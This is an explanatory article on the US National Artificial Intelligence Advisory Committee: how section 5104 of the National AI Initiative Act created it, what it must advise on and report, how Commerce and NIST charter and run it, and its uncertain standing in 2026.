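# The US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee: how the National AI Initiative Act created it and what the law requires

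## How the committee became law

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that the US Congress created to advise the President and a White House office on artificial intelligence. Section 5104 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 requires the Secretary of Commerce to establish the committee. The Act became law on 1 January 2021 as Division E of Public Law 116-283, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. It appears in title 15, chapter 119 of the U.S. Code (2020). A senator had first proposed an AI advisory committee in the Commerce Department three years earlier, and other bills in the intervening years would have given the job to the National Science Foundation or the Department of Energy.

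### The laws and bodies involved

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets US defense policy and authorizes defense spending, although it does not itself provide the money, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act* notes. The Senate had passed one in each of the previous 59 years, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for FY2021, Conference Report* (2020). Because the bill passes so reliably, members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to it, and the Act was one of these. The Act tells the President to establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative (the Initiative), a federal program of AI research, standards, education and coordination. The Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) must set up a National Artificial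 Intelligence Initiative Office (the Initiative Office) to serve as the Initiative's public point of contact and provide staff support to two committees. One is the Interagency Committee of federal agency officials, which coordinates the Initiative and writes its strategic plan. The other is NAIAC, which is meant to bring in people from universities, companies and civil society.

NAIAC is also subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which governs panels that advise the executive branch. An agency must file a charter before such a panel can start work, and the panel must generally hold public meetings and make its records public. These panels can only make recommendations. Section 14 of FACA ends most of them after two years unless they are renewed, so Congress must write an exemption into the law if it wants a committee to last longer without renewal.

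### Proposals before 2020

An AI advisory committee in the Commerce Department was proposed before any of the bills that led directly to section 5104. On 12 December 2017, Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced S. 2217, a bill to require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a Federal Advisory Committee on the Development and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence (Congressional Record, *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions*, 2017). In the bill's short title, the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, "FUTURE" stands for "Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution" (U.S. Congress, 2017).

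The committee in that bill would have advised the Secretary of Commerce, whereas NAIAC advises the President. A section-by-section summary from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell lists the committee's concerns as US competitiveness, effects on the workforce, unbiased development of AI and individual privacy. The bill never got past the Senate Commerce Committee. ProPublica's tracking page, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017), shows no major action after the day the bill was introduced.

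The name "National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee" appears in the *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (S. 1558), a bill that Senators Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz introduced in May 2019. The bill had the same basic arrangement as the 2021 law: a presidential initiative, a coordinating office under OSTP, an interagency committee of officials and an advisory committee of experts. But it put the advisory committee under the Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US academic research. The NSF Director would appoint the members in consultation with the OSTP Director, and no more than half of them could represent the AI industry.

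Under S. 1558 the committee would have advised the OSTP Director and the Interagency Committee, so its advice would have gone to the officials running the program and not to the President. It had seven matters to assess:

- trends and developments in AI, including forecasts;
- progress in carrying out the initiative;
- whether the initiative needed revision;
- the balance of its parts and their funding;
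- whether its priorities were helping to keep the US in the lead;
- its management and coordination;
- whether it dealt adequately with societal, ethical, legal, environmental and workforce concerns.

Under S. 1558, the committee would report every four years to the NSF Director and to one committee in each chamber of Congress. The four years ran from "the most recent assessment", so the bill set no deadline for the first report. It exempted the committee from section 14 of FACA, under the heading "Exemption from sunset".

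Heinrich also tried to enact the text through the defense bill. A draft amendment to the fiscal 2020 NDAA, again titled *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act*, would have added the whole proposal as a new title XVII, with the advisory committee at section 1714. The committee provision is the same as in S. 1558 except for section numbers. Congress created no such committee that year, and the next attempt came from the House.

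### The House text of 2020

On 12 March 2020, Eddie Bernice Johnson, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216 with four other members. The Act developed directly from this bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), and took its name from it.

H.R. 6216 moved the advisory committee from NSF to the Secretary of Energy, who would establish it in consultation with the OSTP Director and appoint its members. The bill contains no explanation for this change. Title V creates an AI research program at the Department of Energy, but the bill also has separate titles for NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department.

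The bill also raised the advisory committee's standing. Its advice would now go to the President and the Initiative Office. The Interagency Committee was no longer a formal recipient, but it had to consider the recommendations in its own work, including the strategic plan. In that plan, officials would set goals and metrics for the Initiative, and the outside advisers on the committee would review how far the Initiative had met them.

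The list of subjects grew from seven to nine. One new subject was US competitiveness, including how American investment in AI research compares internationally. The other was cooperation with allies on research and standards, which S. 1558 had left to the Interagency Committee. There were smaller changes to the existing subjects. The review of trends in AI became a review of the state of the science, "including progress towards artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Safety and security were added to the subject on societal concerns, and the environment and the workforce were dropped from it. The workforce later became a separate subject.

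H.R. 6216 also dropped the cap on industry members and asked instead for a broad mix of people from academic institutions, companies, nonprofit and civil society groups, and federal laboratories. It replaced the loose reporting deadline with a requirement to report within one year of enactment and at least every three years after that. The reports would go to the President and the same two congressional committees as before. The bill kept the exemption from section 14 of FACA.

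The bill reached the NDAA less than four months later. On 1 July 2020 the House Armed Services Committee met to mark up (amend and approve) that year's defense bill, H.R. 6395. Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, offered the Initiative as an amendment with the log number 394. The committee handled it "en bloc", as part of a package treated as one item. In the amendment file from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Initiative, a division creating a government-wide AI program, has one line on the cover list. The package's 53 amendments also include requests for briefings on botulinum vaccines and on ammunition designed to travel through water.

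Horn's section on the advisory committee repeats the March text, including the Secretary of Energy, nine subjects and two congressional committees, with no subcommittee. Only the cross-references and the section number differ, and the new number, 5104, is the one it still has. The rest of the division changed more. H.R. 6216 had excluded the head of the Department of Defense from its definition of "agency head", and Horn's version, now part of a defense bill, removed that exception. It also added a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers, and a sense of Congress that the government should prevent harmful AI, including general systems that "may become self-aware or uncontrollable". Since the markup did not change the committee provision, every difference between the committee in the March draft and the one enacted must have been introduced after Horn's text.

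### What changed before enactment

The final law gives the committee a different parent department, a longer list of subjects, a mandatory subcommittee and many more recipients in Congress for its reports. The table compares the three main versions.

| | S. 1558 (May 2019) | H.R. 6216 and Horn's amendment (March and July 2020) | Enacted section 5104 (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the committee | Director of NSF | Secretary of Energy | Secretary of Commerce |
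| Whom that official consults | OSTP Director, on appointments | OSTP Director | OSTP Director and five other senior officials |
| Whom the committee advises | OSTP Director and Interagency Committee | President and Initiative Office | President and Initiative Office |
| Subjects of advice | Seven | Nine | Thirteen |
| Cap on industry members | Half | None | None |
| Law enforcement subcommittee | No | No | Yes |
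| First report | No fixed date | Within one year | Within one year |
| Later reports | Every four years | At least every three years | At least every three years |
| Who receives reports | NSF Director and two congressional committees | President and two congressional committees | President and ten congressional committees |

The four added subjects are the workforce, government operations, accountability and legal rights, and opportunities for different geographic regions. The last two are items 12 and 13, at the end of the list in the U.S. Code. The same section requires the committee's chairperson to establish a subcommittee on AI and law enforcement. Neither earlier bill had an equivalent provision.

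The other additions bring in the security and justice agencies. *National AI Advisory Committee*, a summary of the provision on the forum GreaterWrong, lists the officials whom the Secretary of Commerce must now consult: the heads of the Energy, Defense and State Departments, the OSTP Director, the Director of National Intelligence and the Attorney General. The Energy Department thus went from running the committee to being one of six bodies consulted on its creation. The House Science Committee was the only House recipient in the March draft, but the list in the U.S. Code also includes the House committees on intelligence and the judiciary.

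The change to the advisory committee came between the markup on 1 July and 3 December 2020, when House and Senate negotiators filed their agreed text. The House passed its version of the NDAA on 21 July. A day later, the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020) described the bill's AI provisions as Horn's amendment, based on H.R. 6216. The release reports one AI measure added during the floor debate, a center for AI at the federal oceans and weather agency, and mentions no change to the advisory committee. This suggests that the change was made in the later negotiations with the Senate, but it is not conclusive, because a press release celebrating a bill could easily omit edits to one section.

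The Senate had meanwhile returned to the older idea of a committee in Commerce. Cantwell, Young and Markey reintroduced their bill as S. 3771 on 20 May 2020 (ProPublica, *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020*, 2020). According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Promote Development*, the bill would make Commerce responsible for leading government policy on AI and have it create an advisory committee to report within 18 months. The announcement names four areas of concern: the workforce, privacy, innovation and unbiased AI.

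On 22 July, the day after the House passed the NDAA, the Senate Commerce Committee approved S. 3771 with an amendment. The committee's *Cantwell Bill Promoting Development and Understanding of Artificial Intelligence Passes Commerce Committee* lists a fifth area, the use of AI in law enforcement and security. The Benton Institute's *Committee Approves Bills, Nominations* records three amendments to the bill at that meeting, one under Cantwell's name and two under the name Scott, but does not describe their content.

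S. 3771 shared several features with the enacted law that H.R. 6216 lacked: it put the Secretary of Commerce in charge, treated the workforce as a separate subject, and addressed law enforcement. LegiScan's *US SB3771*, an entry in a legislative database, also indexes the bill under rural conditions and urban affairs, which resemble the law's subject on geographic regions. The timing also fits, because senators on the committee had settled on this text before the NDAA negotiations. The bill is a plausible source for the changes, but the resemblance is the only evidence in these documents, and none of them records a decision to merge the two proposals.

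The bill's House counterpart, which Pete Olson and Jerry McNerney introduced on 9 July according to LegiScan's *US HB7559* (2020), would have put the advisory committee under NSF and had it advise the President. Both men had also co-sponsored H.R. 6216, which would have put its committee under the Department of Energy. Within four months, they had backed placing the committee under two different agencies, neither of them Commerce.

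The reason for the final choice is harder to establish than the likely timing, because neither the bill texts nor the sponsors' announcements explain why the committee moved from Energy to Commerce, why it gained those four subjects, or why law enforcement warranted a subcommittee. S. 3771 shows that some senators wanted Commerce to lead on AI policy in general, but it does not show that this argument decided the negotiations.

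### Conference, veto and override

The two chambers had passed different defense bills, so members of both had to negotiate a single text in a conference. The Senate had approved its bill, S. 4049, on 23 July by 86 votes to 14. According to Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, the Senate took up H.R. 6395 on 16 November and replaced its entire text with that of S. 4049, which put the two versions formally in dispute. The negotiators filed their conference report, H. Rept. 116-617, on 3 December.

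Each chamber votes on a conference report as a whole, so members could not vote separately on the AI division. The House agreed to the report on 8 December. The Senate agreed to it on 11 December by 84 votes to 13, according to the archived congressional record of the *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021*, and the bill went to the President the same day.

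President Donald Trump vetoed the bill on 23 December, but none of his objections concerned AI. In his veto message, he complained that the bill left in place Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He also objected to the renaming of military bases and to limits on bringing troops home from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea.

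Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. The House voted to override on 28 December 2020, and the Senate did so on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13. The Senate vote made the bill Public Law 116-283, as Kamarck and Kapp record in *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, and started the one-year period in which the committee's first report was due.

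## What the committee must advise on, and to whom

Section 5104(d) of the Act requires the committee to advise the President and the Initiative Office "on matters related to the Initiative". It then lists thirteen subjects, introduced by the word "including", so the committee may also take up matters not on the list. The table groups the subjects by theme, gives their numbers in the U.S. Code, and marks those that mention the Initiative or its strategic plan.

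| Theme | Subject | Refers to the Initiative? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Initiative | 2. Progress in carrying it out, judged against the Interagency Committee's metrics | Yes |
| | 6. Whether it needs updating | Yes |
| | 7. The balance of its activities and funding | Yes |
| | 8. Whether the strategic plan is helping to keep the US in the lead | Yes |
| | 9. Its management, coordination and activities | Yes |
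| State of the field | 1. US competitiveness, including research investment in the international context | No |
| | 3. The state of the science, including progress toward artificial general intelligence | No |
| Effects on society | 4. The workforce | No |
| | 10. Whether the Initiative adequately addresses ethical, legal, safety, security and other societal issues | Yes |
| | 12. Accountability and legal rights | No |
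| | 13. Opportunities for different regions, including urban, Tribal and rural communities | No |
| Government use | 5. Using the Initiative's resources to improve government operations | Yes |
| International cooperation | 11. Work with strategic allies on research, standards and compatible regulations | No |

### What the subjects cover

The five subjects on the Initiative itself make the committee an outside reviewer of the officials' work. But the strategic plan, which sets the metrics, was due by 1 January 2023, a year after the committee's first report was due. If the committee had reported on time, it might have had no metrics to apply.

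NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) recommends 24 actions. Only some concern managing federal AI policy, such as funding the Initiative Office and filling vacant White House posts, and none of the 24 headings mentions the strategic plan or its metrics.

The law includes artificial general intelligence in the state of the science on which the committee must advise, but no title in NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), a list of the committee's publications, mentions it. The closest are two documents from October 2023. One presents findings on future risks, including malicious use and ways around safety measures. The other is a statement on existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. In it, the committee wrote that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks".

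The workforce subject covers using AI to train workers, the consequences of technology displacing them, and training for jobs that lead to economic self-sufficiency. This job training is for people with barriers to employment and historically underrepresented groups, including minorities, Native Americans, people on low incomes and people with disabilities.

Subject 12, accountability, was one of the four added during 2020, and it extends furthest beyond the Initiative's own activities. It covers how the government should oversee AI systems, with or without regulation, who is responsible when an AI system violates existing law, and how to balance innovation against individual rights.

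The law lists health care, cybersecurity, infrastructure and disaster recovery as examples of government operations. In October 2023 the committee also recommended that each agency make AI procurement a priority and include it in its plan for a change of president.

### How far the tie to the Initiative limits the advice

The opening words, "matters related to the Initiative", apply to all thirteen subjects. On a narrow reading, the committee could discuss legal liability for AI, for example, only where it affects the federal program. On a broad reading, Congress listed liability because it considered the subject related to the Initiative, so the committee doesn't need to show any further link.

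The Initiative's purposes favor the broad reading, because few questions of AI policy fall outside them. Under section 5101 in the U.S. Code, they include leading the world in the development and use of trustworthy AI "in the public and private sectors" and preparing the workforce for AI across the whole economy and society.

The committee used this freedom in its first report, which called for immigration reform and an international coalition to apply AI to climate problems. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) includes a recommendation that emerging economies take part in global AI summits, although subject 11 mentions only "strategic allies". In a draft for the incoming Trump administration, NAIAC (2025) proposed regulating tools that make fake nude images and giving tax credits to small businesses that invest in AI.

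The Act is stricter about intelligence work. The Initiative may not affect intelligence sources and methods, and the Act gives nobody associated with the Initiative authority to direct intelligence activities or change the classification of information. These limits do not remove any subject from the list the committee must advise on.

Section 5101(e) terminates the Initiative after ten years, on 1 January 2031. Section 5104 sets no end date for the committee, and the committee's exemption from section 14 of FACA removes the usual two-year limit, so as the law is written, the committee would outlast the program it advises on.

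It is unclear what work the committee would have once the Initiative ended. There would be no current Initiative to review under subjects 2 and 6 to 10, and no Initiative resources to use under subject 5. The other six subjects would still make sense on their own, but the opening words would tie them to a program that had ended. The Initiative Office's duties also relate to the Initiative, so the President could be the only working recipient left. A future administration could argue that the committee's purpose had ended, while the committee's supporters could point out that Congress set no end date for it.

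Before then, Congress may pass a new law that could extend the Initiative or give the committee a mandate of its own. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on 14 January 2026, lists reauthorization of the Act among the legislation the hearing would inform.

### What the recipients must do with the advice

Neither the President nor the Initiative Office has to adopt the committee's advice, and section 5104 does not require them to reply. Under section 6(b) of FACA, however, when a committee that advises the President submits a public report, the President or a delegate has one year to tell Congress what action will follow, or why none will. NAIAC appears to fall under this rule. The President had received its first report by June 2023, so the response to Congress would have been due by June 2024. It is unclear whether anyone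 sent one.

The Interagency Committee has a more specific duty, which Congress carried over from H.R. 6216. Under section 5103(d)(4), it must "take into consideration" NAIAC's recommendations when it coordinates agencies, writes the strategic plan and proposes the Initiative's yearly budget. It must also consider existing reports and the views of universities, states, industry and others. Officials do not have to explain how they used the advice, so people outside government cannot easily check whether they considered it.

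The committee's influence therefore depends mostly on whether an administration likes its ideas. The best evidence of its influence is President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. In a summary of its own impact, the committee says the order put many of its recommendations into practice (NAIAC, 2024). The committee had proposed chief AI officers in federal agencies and a council to coordinate technology policy. The order required every agency to designate a chief AI officer and created a White House AI Council. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

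The resemblance is close, but the committee drew up the comparison itself, and some of its other examples are weaker. It counts the order's pilot of a shared national computing resource for researchers as a response to its advice, yet the order credits the task force that Congress had created to plan that resource. The committee also marks its December 2023 recommendation for an AI Safety Institute at NIST as implemented. But NAIAC's *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023) refers to the institute's "mandated outputs", which suggests that the government had already decided to create it.

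### Whether the Initiative Office still operates

The Initiative Office may no longer be working as Congress intended. In its first report, the committee asked the White House to fill vacant AI posts, starting with the office's director, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. In a January 2025 draft for the new administration, the committee again asked for a "fully staffed and resourced" office, with a director who would report to a chief technology officer. The committee evidently thought the office was short of staff and money, but its requests do not establish that the office had closed.

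The office's status in 2026 is uncertain. The House Science Committee's January 2026 account of the Act describes coordinating the Initiative as OSTP's task and does not mention the office there. That could be a simplification, since the office belongs to OSTP. The Act also allows the OSTP Director to "establish or designate" an office, so an existing team could do the work under another name. The Act requires an office with sufficient staff until Congress changes that requirement or the Initiative ends. If nobody is doing the office's work, one of the two recipients the law names for the committee's advice is not operating.

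### The adverse event recommendation

Little has to happen after the committee gives its advice, as its November 2023 recommendation on adverse event reporting shows. An adverse event is a harmful incident involving a product in use. The term is common in medicine, where doctors and patients report drug side effects.

The committee recommended that the federal government pilot such a system for AI. Developers, organizations that deploy AI and ordinary users could report harm that occurred after a system's release. The committee argued that the risks of advanced AI models were poorly understood, which made it hard to design regulation to address them. The proposal fits subjects 10, on safety and security, and 12, on oversight of AI systems.

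The committee probably voted on 15 November, the date of the only public meeting NAIAC lists for that month. NIST classifies the document as a recommendation, separate from the committee's "non-decisional" papers.

The committee also made related proposals. In October, NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023) called for a rapid response team, sponsored by several agencies, to catalog AI incidents and record vulnerabilities. In December, the committee suggested that the AI Safety Institute explore a "safe harbor" in which organizations could share information about adverse events.

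The White House does not appear to have answered the November recommendation. In its May 2024 report, the committee noted that the government had implemented the AI Safety Institute proposal, but it did not say the same of the proposal on adverse events. The pilot is also missing from the main proposals in the January 2025 draft, although the committee suggested a global network of response teams to report on AI incidents.

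In June 2025, Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* argued that the government could build a system for reporting AI incidents in stages, without a large new agency. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published the following month, recommends that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute) strengthen the government's capacity for AI incident response. This overlaps with the committee's October proposal, but responding to incidents is different from giving the public a way to report them.

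*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which cites the committee's 2023 work on how reports can reveal new risks, was still written for policymakers who had yet to decide on reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a commentator named Thierer warns that a reporting policy would be hard to enact because reports could expose companies to lawsuits. Jeanmarie, of the nonprofit Future Society, replies that a company that takes part and acts on what it learns would have evidence that it had behaved reasonably.

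### When reports were due and what the committee delivered

Besides giving ongoing advice, the committee must submit formal reports under section 5104(f). These go to the President and ten congressional committees, five in each chamber, and must cover the thirteen subjects and law enforcement. The first was due by 1 January 2022, and the law requires another at least "once every 3 years thereafter".

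The committee could not have met the first deadline, because the Secretary of Commerce appointed no members until April 2022. The first report is dated May 2023, 16 months after the deadline. NIST announced on 22 June 2023, in *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*, that the committee had delivered the report to the President. Nextgov/FCW's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023) described it as the first report Congress had mandated.

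The report did not cover everything the law requires. The committee's leaders acknowledged that they had left out law enforcement because the subcommittee on that subject had only just received its members. They opened the report with a letter to the President and wrote that Members of Congress were also an intended audience. NIST's announcement does not mention delivery to the ten congressional committees, so it is unclear whether the report formally reached them.

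Section 5104(f) does not settle when the three years before the second report began. If they ran from the original deadline for the first report, the second was due by 1 January 2025. This reading gives Congress a fixed schedule that a late report cannot push back. If "thereafter" means the time after a report exists, the three years ran from the actual delivery of the first report, and the second was due by June 2026 at the latest.

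The Year Two report of May 2024 would have been early enough on either reading. NIST lists it as non-decisional, but it lists the Year 1 report the same way, so the label does not prove that a report fails to meet the legal duty. The Year Two report's content comes closer to what the law requires, because it summarizes the committee's findings and recommendations and includes the law enforcement subcommittee's work.

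The greater difficulty is whether the report reached everyone the law requires. In the Year Two report, the committee described its "congressionally mandated audience" as "the President and the Executive Branch", leaving out Congress. It also presented the report as part of a yearly series, not as the one due under section 5104(f). Unless someone sent it to the ten congressional committees, it did not satisfy the law.

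The other candidate is the report for the Trump administration. Its draft wrongly dates the Act to 20 December 2019 and states that President Trump signed it, when Congress enacted it over his veto in 2021. NAIAC's *Draft Agenda* (2025) scheduled a vote on the report for 28 January 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations for the new admin* (2025) reported that members had approved it and that it would go to NIST and the Secretary of Commerce before the White House.

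That report would have been about four weeks late for the January 2025 deadline but well ahead of the 2026 one. But nothing confirms that it reached the White House or Congress. If neither it nor the Year Two report went to the ten committees, the second report was overdue by December 2026 under either reading of the deadline.

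## How Commerce and NIST set up and run the committee

The Secretary of Commerce establishes and charters the committee and appoints its members. Under both of the committee's charters, its reports go to the President and Congress through the Secretary, so the department would share responsibility with the committee for any failure to deliver them. NIST runs the committee day to day, although section 5104 does not mention NIST.

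### The Secretary's powers

The Secretary of Commerce must consult six other senior officials when establishing the committee but need not consult them when choosing its members. The U.S. Code gives the Secretary alone the power to appoint members.

Members must bring expertise and perspectives from universities, companies in a range of sectors, federal laboratories, and nonprofit and civil society groups, including civil rights and disability rights organizations. They must also represent different parts of the country. The required knowledge ranges from research and technical standards to ethics, education, security and economic competitiveness. The law sets no quota for any group, so the Secretary has broad discretion in choosing members.

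Before choosing members, the Secretary must "seek and give consideration to" recommendations from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientists, and the defense and law enforcement communities. The Secretary can reject all of these recommendations.

Section 5104 does not set the number of members, the length of their terms or how often they meet. It mentions a chairperson but does not specify who appoints one. It allows travel expenses for members from outside government but provides no budget. The charters fill these gaps, mostly by giving power to the Secretary, who appoints the chair and vice chair. Members are unpaid.

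### The FACA exemption and the two charters

Section 5104(h) requires the Secretary to charter the committee under FACA but exempts it from the two-year limit in section 14, which Congress has since moved to section 1013 of title 5. Section 14 also requires committees that Congress created to file a new charter every two years. The exemption from that rule probably explains why Commerce could write charters for this committee that last more than two years.

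NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter*, which a Commerce official signed on 13 September 2021, gives the committee's duration as "Continuing", but the charter itself expires three years after filing. The Act requires the committee to exist and sets no end date for it. Under FACA, however, the committee needs a current charter to operate. If a charter lapsed, the Secretary would still be legally required to issue another, and the committee could do nothing until then.

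Commerce filed the second NIST charter on 13 September 2024, exactly three years after the first was signed. The second charter runs until September 2028 unless the government ends or renews it sooner.

| | 2021 charter | 2024 charter |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated yearly operating cost | $300,000 | $750,000 |
| Estimated staff (full-time equivalent) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Life of the charter | Three years | Four years |
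| Number of members | At least 9 | 9 to 35 |
| Members' terms | Three years | Usually three years; one or two allowed, to stagger terms |
| Chair's tenure | Two years | Up to two years |
| Minimum number of meetings | Two a year | Two a year |

The estimated operating cost, which covers travel, meetings and contractors, rose by 150 percent, while the staff estimate rose by only half a post. Neither charter gives a reason. The first charter's estimates date from before the committee had any members, so the second's may reflect actual costs. These are estimates of what NIST will spend and don't guarantee the committee any money.

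### What NIST does

The Act assigns the job of supporting the committee to the Initiative Office in the White House, but the charters assign it to NIST, specifically its Information Technology Laboratory and Director's Office. NIST must also ensure that the committee complies with FACA and Commerce's own rules.

The two arrangements can coexist because NIST is part of Commerce, which must establish the committee, and section 5104 doesn't stop the Secretary from using NIST. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, Commerce worked with the Initiative Office to recruit the first members, while NIST was to provide administrative support. With the office's current state uncertain, the committee now depends on NIST for its staff.

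NIST exercises its most important power through the designated federal officer, the government employee who oversees a FACA committee. The Director of NIST chooses this person from the staff of the Information Technology Laboratory. The officer calls or approves every meeting of the committee and its subcommittees, prepares and approves every agenda, and must attend the meetings. The officer can adjourn a meeting after deciding that doing so is in the public interest, and chairs meetings if the President directs it.

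The committee's chair has much less control over the calendar. The officer consults the chair about the regular meetings, and only the President or the officer can ask for extra ones. The members can decide what to recommend, but the charter gives them no way to call a meeting themselves, even if NIST stops calling them.

NIST also tells each member in what capacity they serve, which determines the ethics rules that apply. People whom the Secretary appoints for their own expertise become special government employees. They are subject to conflict of interest laws and, under the 2024 charter, must file a confidential financial disclosure every year and take ethics training. People who speak for a particular interest serve as "Representatives", and the charter does not list the same duties for them. This distinction matters because many members come from AI companies. Members with a conflict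 of interest in a matter also do not count toward the quorum for it. The quorum is half of the remaining members if the committee has an even number of members, or a simple majority if it has an odd number.

### Appointments and meetings from 2021 to 2025

Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, announced the committee on 8 September 2021 and called for nominations. The department appointed the first 27 members on 14 April 2022. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* lists their affiliations. Miriam Vogel of the nonprofit EqualAI became chair and James Manyika of Google became vice chair.

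Twelve of the 27 worked for companies, including Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and Anthropic, and another led BSA, a software trade association. These 13 industry members made up just under half the list, which would have met the cap on industry members that Congress dropped in 2020. Seven members came from universities, and the other seven came from nonprofits, foundations, research groups and the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions. No member was listed with a federal laboratory, although the Act includes the laboratories among the places members should represent.

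The committee first met on 4 May 2022. Lynne Parker, director of the Initiative Office, and the acting head of OSTP spoke at the meeting, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*. MeriTalk reported that Vogel announced five working groups and that each member was to join two. The groups covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness and international cooperation. These topics match several of the subjects in the Act, but no group was assigned to review the Initiative's management or budget.

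In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce added four members: Aneesh Chopra, a former US chief technology officer; Christopher Howard of Arizona State University; Angie Cooper of Heartland Forward; and Beth Cobert, a former acting director of the Office of Personnel Management. By then the department had announced 31 members in all.

After the presidential election, the committee worked on a report advising the new administration. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2024) scheduled a first version for presentation to the members on 12 December. A week later, a Federal Register notice from NIST announced a three-hour meeting for 28 January 2025, with briefings from outside experts. The agenda NIST later issued for that meeting allowed one hour and listed only the report.

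MeriTalk's *Fed AI Committee Offers Recommendations for Trump* confirms that the meeting took place on that date. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* (2025) quotes Vogel at the meeting calling the recommendations "the start of a dialog" with the administration's AI leadership. There is no sign that the committee has met since.

### The committee's standing in 2026

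The Act still requires the committee and its charter is in force, but NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, the committee's official web page, lists no scheduled meetings and no members. NIST last updated the page on 22 July 2026, and it had not changed by late November. The page carried the same notice about meetings in July 2025. Anyone who wants to know who the members are has to email NIST.

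The committee may now have very few members. The first 27 had three-year terms, which would have run out in April 2025. Commerce could have reappointed some of them, but no announcement has appeared. If it reappointed nobody and made no new appointments, the only remaining members would be the four appointed in September 2024, whose terms run until 2027. The charter requires at least nine members.

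NIST still invites people to apply. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), scheduled for publication on 18 April 2025, sought nominations for several advisory bodies, including this committee. It barred registered federal lobbyists from serving in an individual capacity. In a later, undated bulletin, NIST added that members "may also be asked" for advice on topics in America's AI Action Plan, such as AI innovation, AI infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The web page has the same wording.

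This suggests that someone at NIST considered what the committee could do for the current administration. But it is weak evidence of a plan to revive the committee, because NIST seeks nominations for its advisory committees every year and nothing shows that the administration has asked this one for anything.

NIST still uses advisory committees. It called its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which advises on NIST's own policies and budget, to a meeting in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The AI committee's charter requires at least two meetings a year, but the committee seems to have held one in 2025 and none in 2026.

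The White House has meanwhile sought advice from other bodies. In October 2026 President Trump formed an AI task force of senior officials, which reports to him and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force has 120 days to do its work and has commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology.

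### What a basis in statute protects

Congress requires some FACA committees by law, while agencies or Presidents set up others because they want the advice. The difference matters most when an administration wants fewer committees. In 2019, Trump ordered agencies to terminate at least a third of their committees, but the order covered only those "not mandated by statute", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Checking In on USDOT Advisory Committees*.

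The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, had a committee without that protection. GSA's *Acquisition Policy Federal Advisory Committee Charter* (2022) describes it as "a discretionary advisory committee" established under the agency's own authority. GSA renewed the charter in 2024, and around that October the committee began to study how government could use AI responsibly to become more efficient.

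It lasted only a few more months. On 19 February 2025 Trump signed an executive order that ended several advisory committees by name and told officials to identify other unnecessary ones. Six days later, a GSA official emailed the committee's members to say that the agency had terminated it. GSA had created the committee by choice and could end it the same way. Its charter contradicts The Fulcrum's *Federal AI Advisory Committee Disbanded Under Trump's Executive Order*, which describes the committee as statutory. By the article's own account of the rules, that would have made the termination unlawful.

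The Secretary of Commerce could not lawfully do this to NAIAC, because section 5104 states that the Secretary "shall" establish it, and only Congress can remove that duty.

The law gives the members much less protection, as the case of the National Science Board shows. Congress created the board in 1950 to oversee NSF, and only Congress can dissolve it. Its members serve staggered six-year terms so that they aren't all replaced at once. On 24 April 2026 the administration dismissed all 22 of them by email, without explanation, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. The board still existed in law, but it had no members for its next meeting, which was less than two weeks away. Members said they had been about to release a report on the US losing scientific ground to China.

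NAIAC's members are easier to remove than the board's. The Act gives them no fixed term, and the 2024 charter adds that members "serve at the discretion of the Secretary of Commerce." The 2021 charter had applied the Secretary's discretion to second terms. The new sentence may only state a power the Secretary already had, but it leaves members little ground to object to dismissal.

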